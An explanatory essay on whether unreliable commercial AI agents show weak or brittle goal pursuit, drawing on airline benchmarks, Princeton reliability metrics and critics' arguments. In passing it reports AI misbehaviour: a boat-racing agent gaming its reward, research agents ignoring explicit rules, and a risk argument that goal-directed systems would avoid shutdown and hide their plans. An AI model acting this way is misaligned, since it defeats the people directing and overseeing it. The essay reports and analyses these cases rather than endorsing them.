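# Unreliable commercial AI agents as evidence of weak and brittle agency

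## Commercial AI agents and the idea of pursuing a goal

A commercial AI agent is a software product in which a language model uses tools to complete a customer's task over many steps. A language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. A chatbot only provides that answer, so a traveller who asks how to change a flight gets instructions and has to make the change themselves. An agent can look up the booking and change the flight for them.

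*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents and found that 24 were released, or received major updates to their agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. Agents also make erratic mistakes, and their users tend to supervise them closely. Some writers infer from this that today's AI systems are far from pursuing goals in any sustained sense. Whether they are right depends partly on what the agents do when they run and partly on what "pursuing a goal" means.

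### A flight change, step by step

Suppose a traveller opens an airline's chat window and asks to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock airline for testing agents on such requests. It has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy for the agent to follow, so we can trace the task in some detail.

The model begins with one long piece of text, which holds the airline's policy, the traveller's message and a list of tools. The tools are functions in ordinary software. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the mock airline's tools, which include get_reservation_details, search_direct_flight and update_reservation_flights. The model can only write text and cannot run the tools itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the details the tool needs,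 such as a reservation number.

The scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, does everything else. It picks out the tool call, runs the function on the reservations database, adds the result to the end of the text and feeds the whole text back to the model. The model then writes more text, such as another tool call or a message to the traveller. This repeats until the task is done, the agent hands the traveller over to a member of staff, or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

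In the flight case, the agent first needs the customer's user ID and the reservation number. If the customer has forgotten the number, the agent can open each reservation listed in their profile until it finds the Tuesday flight. It then has to check the fare, because the policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets and allows them on other tickets only if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. The booking system doesn't enforce these rules, so if the model calls for a forbidden change, the change goes through. When the ticket does qualify, the agent searches Thursday's flights, works out the difference in price, asks which stored credit card or gift card to use, lists the details of the change and waits for an explicit yes before calling the update tool. The policy also limits the agent to one tool call at a time and doesn't let it message the customer in the same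 step, so even this small task takes something like eight rounds of the loop.

The model retains nothing between rounds. Any continuity the agent has comes from the text that the scaffold passes back each round and from the tendencies the model learned in training. The traveller's request is a sentence near the top of that text, followed by a growing amount of search results and chat, and the agent stays on task only as long as the model's output keeps depending on that sentence.

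An agent's performance can change greatly when developers swap the model and keep the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for a single scaffold run with each of 14 models on 50 airline tasks. The agent completed 54% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% with DeepSeek R1. Those models are now well out of date, but the comparison is a reason not to talk about "the agent" as if it were one thing with one level of skill.

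In the *AppSci-Bench* (2026) version of the airline test, a run passes if the database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement doesn't affect the score. An agent that changed the right flight without waiting for the customer to confirm would therefore pass. The score measures how well the agent performs, but not whether it was pursuing a goal or how dangerous it would be if it were.

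### What companies sell

Coding agents read code, edit files, run tests and try again when the tests fail. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives figures from a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, though JetBrains has a stake in the subject because it sells coding agents. Between May and July 2026, 90% of developers used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led with 39%, up from 18% in January, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 21%, OpenAI's Codex at 16% and Cursor at 12%.

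Browsing agents click and type in web pages as a person would. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension for Chrome so that it could operate a user's open tabs, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026). In "Chat" mode the extension only reads the tabs, while in "Work" mode it can fill in forms, send messages and download files. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks it to fill out a registration form "and stop before submitting." Rival products include Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, which *FP-Agent* (2026) counts among the most prominent. The form of these products is still unsettled. OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025, then set its closure for 9 August 2026 and moved the same functions into an app that lets people keep the browser they have, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas,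 Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026).

Customer service agents vary in how much they do, but this is often the company's decision and a poor guide to what the underlying model could do. Southwest Airlines' assistant answers questions about bags and refunds, but it sends customers who want to change a reservation a link to the booking site. It may ask for clarification no more than twice before passing the customer to a person. These details come from the vendor's own account, Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026), which reports that the assistant resolves 45% of cases. Malaysia Airlines' agent, Mavis, handles booking tasks itself, according to OAG's *March 2026* (2026). United's own conversational AI lets travellers rebook flights, as PYMNTS's *As Storm Grounds Flights, Airlines Turn to AI to Handle Disruptions Better* describes,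 but on 11 November 2026 the airline banned outside agents from making reservations for travellers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* attributes the ban to security risks and a possible breach of federal rules.

Research agents search for sources, read them and write up the findings. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists two well-known ones, OpenAI's Deep Research and Ai2 ScholarQA, which answers scientific questions.

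A newer product, OpenAI's "dots", fits none of these headings. Unveiled in September 2026, dots are personal assistants that keep working after the user has closed the chat. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The company's examples, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, include watching for apartments, and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, then starting a refund request once the user approves. These examples are advertising, but watching for apartments has no fixed number of steps, and in that respect it requires more persistence in pursuing a goal than changing a flight does.

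### Thermostats, squirrels and long projects

Calling these products "agents" does not establish whether any of them pursues a goal. Staufer and colleagues note that definitions of the term differ across fields, though most stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to carry out long, complex tasks. Their index nominally requires that a product can pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", through long-term planning. In practice the threshold is much lower, since a product only has to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general description of the task. They use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes and do not mean to imply human-like intentions.

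In computer science, the term "agent" began as a convenience for programmers. Western University's *We the Doomers*, an essay by an engineering academic, describes agents at IBM whose goal was to work out which warehouse aisle a bulk order should come from. Programmers called these programs agents because they could give them a broad goal instead of writing out every instruction. The goal always came from outside the agent, but that alone does not rule out that the agent was pursuing it, since employees also often pursue goals set by others.

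Agency is the capacity to bring something about by acting. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a tendency towards some outcome explains what a system does. The test is to obstruct the system and see whether it changes its behaviour to reach the outcome anyway.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer. So the thermostat is goal-directed to a small degree. But it can only switch the heating on or off, and it relies on one temperature reading, so a candle held under the sensor keeps the heating off even while the room freezes.

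A squirrel looking for food copes with a lot more. If a guard on the pole keeps it from reaching a bird feeder, it tries the fence, then the branch above. If a hawk appears, it breaks off and comes back later. Knowing that the squirrel is after the seeds is a better guide to its next move than knowing which movements it made yesterday, and that is roughly what it means to be highly goal-directed. But its goal changes as hunger gives way to fear and back again, and nobody expects it to spend a month working towards one particular feeder.

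Coherent goal pursuit is the pursuit of one stable goal across time, situations and wordings, without steps that work against each other. For example, a woman spends six years writing a history of her town. She returns to the book after an illness, turns down a job that would leave her no time for it, and doesn't throw out notes she will need later. The condition about wordings is a serious one for a system that runs on text, though it matters little for her, since she would do the same work whether her publisher asked for "the chapter by May" or reminded her of "the May deadline".

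Coherence is a different thing from cleverness. The thermostat never works against itself, and plenty of brilliant people start six books and finish none.

The mock airline's policy contains a good test for the flight agent. It forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but before travel begins it lets customers on those tickets move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. An agent that ran into the prohibition, found this two-step route and offered it to the traveller would be doing something like what the squirrel does at the guard. The airline might not welcome this, since a customer service agent has two parties to satisfy and their goals can differ. An agent that just refused would be following the rule, and the refusal would be very little evidence of whether it was pursuing anything. Even finding the two-step route would show flexibility only over a few minutes,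 far short of six years.

### Weak agency and brittle agency

One way an agent can fall short of coherent goal pursuit is weak agency, in which goals have little sustained influence on behaviour. Suppose the traveller remarks halfway through the chat that the baggage allowance seems low. The agent explains the allowance, offers an extra bag, adds it, wishes the traveller a pleasant trip and ends the conversation without changing the flight. Nothing prevented the change, but the request had stopped affecting the agent's behaviour.

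Brittle agency works in familiar conditions but breaks under small changes. A brittle flight agent would always return to the booking after a customer asked about bags, and it would book the right flight month after month. But if the airline relabeled "economy" as "standard" in its database, the agent would start refusing every request to change a flight.

Counting failed bookings would not distinguish a weak agent from a brittle one. Detecting weak agency requires watching the agent in ordinary conditions, preferably over long runs with distractions, to see whether it returns to its task. Detecting brittleness requires finding conditions in which the agent does well, changing one thing, and comparing its performance on a new run. A brittle agent may pursue its goal persistently within its familiar range, and broader training might widen that range. A weak agent does not pursue its goal persistently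 even in familiar conditions, so such training would have little to extend.

Barres and colleagues tested agents on problems with a customer's phone service. In one condition the agents operated everything themselves, and in the other they talked a simulated customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Success fell by around 20% when the agents had to work through the customer. The models date from the first half of 2025, and the drop is imperfect evidence of brittleness because guiding somebody else through a repair is arguably a harder job, rather than the same job in new surroundings. A human technician might also do worse at it.

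Incidents from real use can be even harder to classify. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. The anecdote is consistent with Sydney being brittle and failing because long conversations were unfamiliar, but also with something closer to weakness, in which its instructions had less effect as the text accumulated.

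People argue over whether commercial agents pursue goals because several arguments for catastrophic AI risk assume systems that do so coherently over long periods. These arguments hold that a system with a lasting goal has reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and hide its plans from anyone who might interfere, since these steps help with almost any goal. But the steps help only later, so the system has to keep the same goal and act on it consistently until then. Staufer and colleagues note that researchers often cite highly capable, agentic systems as a risk factor for losing control of AI. The Western University essay traces the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to the engineer's picture of an agent as something that observes, plans and acts towards its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the image of AI as a "highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent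 entity" and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. If the agents now on sale cannot keep a goal for an afternoon, then the arguments for catastrophe have to be about some other kind of system, and their defenders need to explain how we would get from current agents to that kind of system.

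## The argument from unreliable products to weak agency

Written out in full, the inference from erratic agents to absent goals has four premises:

1. Commercial AI agents are unreliable. They fail often, and sometimes at things they did correctly the day before.
2. A system that pursued goals coherently would not fail in these ways.
3. People supervise agents heavily, which shows that agents cannot carry a goal alone.
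4. The gap between what agents can do in tests and what people can trust them to do every time is closing slowly.

Therefore current systems are far from coherent goal pursuit, and arguments for catastrophe that presuppose it do not apply to them.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed below asserts all four premises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply much of the argument's material, but they do not conclude from agents' unreliability that they lack goals.

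The main argument comes from premises 1 and 2. If coherent goal pursuers do not fail like this and agents do, then agents are not coherent goal pursuers. Premise 3 separately supports the same conclusion, based on how people use agents. Premise 4 adds nothing about today's systems and is there to keep the conclusion from going out of date. Even if we grant all four, "far from" looks too strong, because the premises show at most that agents fall short of coherence. To show that they fall far short, we would have to assume that the more often a system fails, the more weakly it holds its goal. That isn't true of people, since someone who misses the train twice a week may want to get to work just as much as someone who misses it once.

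Without premise 2, the argument supports only the modest conclusion that agents are not yet dependable. That is enough for a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds. Anyone who argues from unreliability to the stronger conclusion that these products have little agency has to defend premise 2.

A single failure can support the modest version of the argument but fit poorly with the strong one. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes on a property site, failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. He reasonably takes this as a sign that such products were nowhere near taking over major parts of people's jobs. But the agent kept trying, and one whose goal had little influence on its behaviour would presumably have abandoned the task after a minute or two.

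### Narayanan and Kapoor on agents

Narayanan and Kapoor hold premise 1. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a "capability-reliability gap" that "shows up over and over" and has been a major barrier to useful agents. Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop has taken over two decades because safety limits how quickly each round can grow. A travel-booking agent has a milder form of the same problem, since a wrong booking does less harm than a collision, but still enough that nobody wants an agent to learn from thousands of them. This explanation attributes unreliability to the harm mistakes do while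 a system is learning, and it would apply just as well to an agent with a perfectly steady goal.

The essay doesn't state premise 3 either, though it is easy to read it that way. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mostly because companies will find that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They also recommend such control. They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving without checking, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They favour methods that engineers already use on other software and machinery, such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Supervision of this kind reflects how much harm a mistake would do. It can make sense even when those supervised can hold a goal, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large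 payment.

The passage closest to the reconstructed conclusion concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss using it to maximise a single objective over a long period. They recall a boat-racing agent that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They think agents trained this way "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings. This forecast covers one way of training agents, not the whole range of products on sale. The boat is also odd evidence for weak agency and, if it bears on premise 2 at all, counts against it. The agent pursued its score with complete consistency, and it was useless to its designers because the score was the wrong thing to pursue.

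They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' or users' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question.

Narayanan has also said what would change his mind about reliability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who expects dangers to emerge faster and with less warning than he does, asked him to imagine an agent dependable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. He replied that it would be "super convincing", but that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could produce one. He still wanted people working on safety to assume that every model will be capable of escaping and copying itself: "Safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult." Anyone who takes that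 advice can't draw much comfort from the last step of the argument, however badly agents perform.

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers drawn towards their view by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood it. Their thesis is that a long chain of causes lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, and that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the systems themselves, so an AI system could not remove them by improving its own design. On this view, a poor model is hardly evidence for the thesis, and a very good one would not refute it. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the separate claim that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". One may well doubt that claim, but it concerns people's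 means of control and doesn't require agents to be weak.

Their best support for premise 4 came in 2026. In February the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that they had coauthored a paper urging developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. In July, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in Seoul, in a keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, that accuracy had risen sharply across models released by three leading companies over about 24 months, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

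He drew from this the practical rule that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running unsupervised. So a general agent might sort holiday photos unattended, but somebody should watch it if it can delete a company's customer records. A company that wants high-stakes work done automatically is better off with software built for that job.

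"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the same audience, and other parts of the talk fit the strong version poorly. He pointed out that unpredictability can be an advantage in an agent that helps with creative writing, because the user wants it to explore different possibilities. If people sometimes want an agent to do something different on every attempt, inconsistency alone can't show that it has no goal. He also called a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian, whether or not those systems are aligned, and said avoiding it would take policy, politics and hard work. There would be little reason to do that work if agents were incapable of owning and running companies. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the loosely specified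 work because of "unknown unknowns", which is a reason for human caution.

Kapoor and Narayanan have come closest to observing agency directly in an experiment on research agents, which they describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). Their team gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, and they finished with more than half of one budget unspent.

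Some of this looks like weak agency, since the instructions seem to have stopped affecting what the agents did. But the agents also kept pursuing unpromising lines of research after criticism, adding caveats instead of changing course, which is closer to stubbornness. The team itself blamed poor judgement. Its members disagreed over whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early view. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative because they come from two papers whose reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts. They also acknowledge that their known position on superintelligence could have influenced the work.

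By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. This leaves room for premise 4, but mainly for open-ended work. The essay does not appear to claim that agents in general are improving slowly.

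People who fear AI much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do can accept premises 1 and 4. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on a joint statement with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The abstract of that statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), predicts that AI systems will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 because of long-tail errors, which are mistakes in the many unusual cases that each come up rarely. The statement allows that a strong form of artificial general intelligence could emerge and change this. Still, the forecasters evidently don't think today's failures remove the reasons to worry about later systems.

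### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, gave premise 4 its best-known slogan. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He said people should picture an agent as an employee or intern, and that nobody hires one for such a job because "they just don't work". In his view, agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. Yet he also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day.

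Karpathy's two remarks are consistent because he was holding agents to a high standard. Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, noticed that Karpathy defined agents differently than he did. An agent can be a good tool for an afternoon's coding and still be a terrible employee. The gaps on Karpathy's list are gaps in skill except for memory, which has the most to do with goals because an agent that forgets its instructions can't pursue anything for months.

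Karpathy expected slow progress because of what he called the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years. Each added nine cuts failures to a tenth, but the gain in percentage points shrinks, from nine for the second nine to less than one for the third. So whether the gap is closing slowly depends partly on whether progress is measured by the proportional drop in failures or in percentage points.

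Within months Karpathy had changed his mind about coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as writing that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in February, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and credited the newer models with more "long-term coherence and tenacity". These terms describe the ability to keep pursuing a goal, but this is one programmer's impression of one kind of agent. He also still thought the agents needed human "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight", as The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* reports. Even so, a well-informed forecast of slow progress needed heavy revision after about four months,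 which is a poor sign for any argument that relies on premise 4.

Coding may have been ahead of other uses. That same February, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported on assistants that run around the clock. Its headline quotes a comparison to "a toddler that needs to be overseen". This supports premise 1 and confirms that people watch these products closely. It gives less support to premise 3, because toddlers need watching for their energetic pursuit of goals as well as their poor judgement.

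### Mimics, libraries and tax offices

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, comes closest to premise 2. On the first day of 2025, he predicted that companies would hype agents all year and that the agents would be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. That summer, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) judged that he had been right. He argued that language models work by mimicry, so agents built on them "have no concept of what it means to delete a database", and whether they make such a blunder depends on what they happen to mimic. An earlier post, *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, lists what a proper agent would need, including common sense and enough of a theory of mind to infer what its user intends.

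If Marcus is right about mimicry, the strong version looks plausible. An agent with no concept of a database, or of what its user wants done with it, can hardly be trying to protect one. But Marcus starts from a theory of what language models are, not from the failures alone, and says that the failures should surprise nobody who accepts the theory. The failures support his theory only to the extent that other explanations predict them less well, and he offers a good alternative explanation in the same article, which is that errors compound.

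Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing the eight or so rounds of the flight change described earlier is 0.95^8, or about 66%. Over forty steps, the chance falls to about 13%. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so their success rates may be higher. But the calculation doesn't involve goals, so an agent that never lost track of the traveller's request would still fail about a third of the time.

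Marcus also expects agents to one day become "among the biggest time-savers humanity has ever known". He doubts that language models alone can achieve this, and wants developers to combine them with explicit symbols and rules and with detailed models of the world. He seems to have since been impressed by at least one product, Claude Code. The aggregator PulseAugur lists a post of his about it under the title "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM". His objection is to relying on language models alone, so it isn't a general argument that AI agents can't have goals.

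Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes brittleness. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes an Apple study that added an irrelevant detail to simple arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, but Mitchell thinks that AI systems still mix excellent answers with baffling ones, even as they have improved.

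Mitchell's argument resembles premise 2 in that it draws a conclusion about the inside of these systems from such errors. She writes that the errors show that whatever internal models of the world the systems have "are not like ours", which is more cautious than saying that they have none. She also writes that a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations", but on the different grounds that it learns by predicting text and has no body and no stake in what happens. "Self-generated" sets a high standard, since an agent could coherently pursue a goal it was given without having any desires of its own.

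In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue, without appealing to unreliability, that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Building on work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all organise what many people know and do. On this account, somebody who types a question into a chatbot is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote the texts behind the answer, though they seem to be dealing only with a machine.

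If they are right, their claim would also hold for an agent that never made a mistake. A library that always finds the book you asked for still has no goals. Their position is therefore much harder to refute than the four-premise argument, since no improvement in products could count against it, but this also means that product failures can't support it.

The comparison with social technologies is more persuasive for a model that answers questions than for an agent that keeps working until a task is done. It also proves less about goals than it seems to, since many social technologies find another way when something blocks them. A tax office, for example, has no desires of its own, but if someone ignores its first letter, it has other ways of collecting the money.

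## How the reliability of agents is measured and what has been found

A success rate is poor evidence for premise 1, the claim that commercial agents are unreliable. Researchers often run each test task only once, so the rate shows how often an agent fails but not whether it fails at tasks it did correctly the day before. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times and also varied the conditions. All six team members were at Princeton, and they include Narayanan, so the main test of premise 1 comes from people who already believed it. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the team chose its measures before running any experiments, to keep its expectations from influencing the choice.

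Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what requests an agent should expect or what conditions it should work in. They instead took four concerns that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is repeated. Robustness means continuing to work well when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence helps a user foresee its failures, and safety is how much harm those failures do.

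### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose an airline repeatedly tests two agents on the same set of customer requests. Agent A always gets the same 80% of the requests right and always gets the rest wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each request right, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Both have a success rate of 80%. Once the airline knows which requests A fails, it can send those to its staff and use A for the rest, but it would have to check everything B does.

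Outcome consistency is the measure that distinguishes A from B. The researchers run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

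For agent A, p is 1 on four out of five tasks and 0 on the rest. Both values give a score of 1, so A's consistency is 1. For agent B, p is 0.8 on every task, so its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

If B tries a task five times and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For A, both figures are 80%, because repeating a task never changes its result. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k tries as pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed as pass^k.

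The relevant figure depends on the job. A programmer who can run B five times and keep the version that passes the tests gets close to the 99.9%. An airline gets one attempt per customer, and if five customers make the same request, there is only a one-in-three chance that all of them get the right answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between one try and several as a sign that an agent can find solutions it doesn't produce consistently. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, but the size of the gap doesn't predict by how much.

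Similar gaps are common outside the Princeton study. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this by defining reliability as repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues accept it because they want a measure that doesn't rise just because accuracy does. The effect appears in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, their study's public dashboard. The least accurate of its 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten of the other agents.

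An earlier preprint of the study used a formula for this measure that overestimated the spread between runs. Any task with mixed results scored below zero, and the software rounded the score up to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded half the time. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses a corrected formula. The uncorrected scores, given in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post, ranged from 30% to 75%, while Princeton University's tracker now shows 55% to 87%. The correction doesn't account for the whole change, because the team also added newer models and repaired its test software between the two versions. Still, the older figures probably make agents look more erratic than they are.

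Even the corrected measure scores erratic agents somewhat too high when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### What the team did

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web, reading files or running code. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The second was τ-bench, the predecessor of the mock airline test described earlier. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

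Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero for models with that option. Results still varied between runs, partly because busy servers do the same arithmetic in slightly different orders, and the tiny differences in the results can change a word. Companies often run agents at higher temperatures, so the researchers warn that their figures may overestimate the reliability of agents in use.

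To test robustness, the researchers made three kinds of change and divided the agent's success rate under each by its normal rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. First, they made tools fail, with timeouts, server errors and garbled replies. Second, they altered formats, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and a field called reservation_id became reservationId. Third, they had an older model, GPT-4o, rewrite each task five ways in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. One sample begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?"

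The test with failing tools was milder than it sounds. The software was set to make 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the study's published pseudocode, it then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore had to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with eight tool calls, it would face at least one failure about 16% of the time.

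To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o check the record of each run for broken rules, such as opening an account without checking the customer's identity or refunding more than the customer had paid.

The table shows how each of the twelve measures works and the range of scores in Princeton University's tracker. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

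| Dimension | Measure | How it works | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are between runs of one task | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
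| Robustness | Faults | Success with failing tools, divided by normal success | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Formats | The same, with altered formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | The same, with reworded tasks | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
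| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

An agent's overall reliability is the average of its consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 times and deletes the customer database on the hundredth would still get an excellent score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures but does not combine any of them, so that a bank can set a minimum for each.

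### What they found

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the mock airline and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were much more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's short list of tools gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does, though they don't rule out other causes.

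The accuracy and reliability scales are hard to compare, however. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because robustness makes up a third of the total and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, which leaves little room to improve. Those high robustness scores may be partly due to an easy test, since the agents faced few tool failures. Overall reliability also averages quantities of different kinds, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Reliability did rise slowly on this index, but an index built differently could have shown a steeper rise.

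The team judged consistency to be low. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. The agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Cost also varied, especially on the GAIA benchmark.

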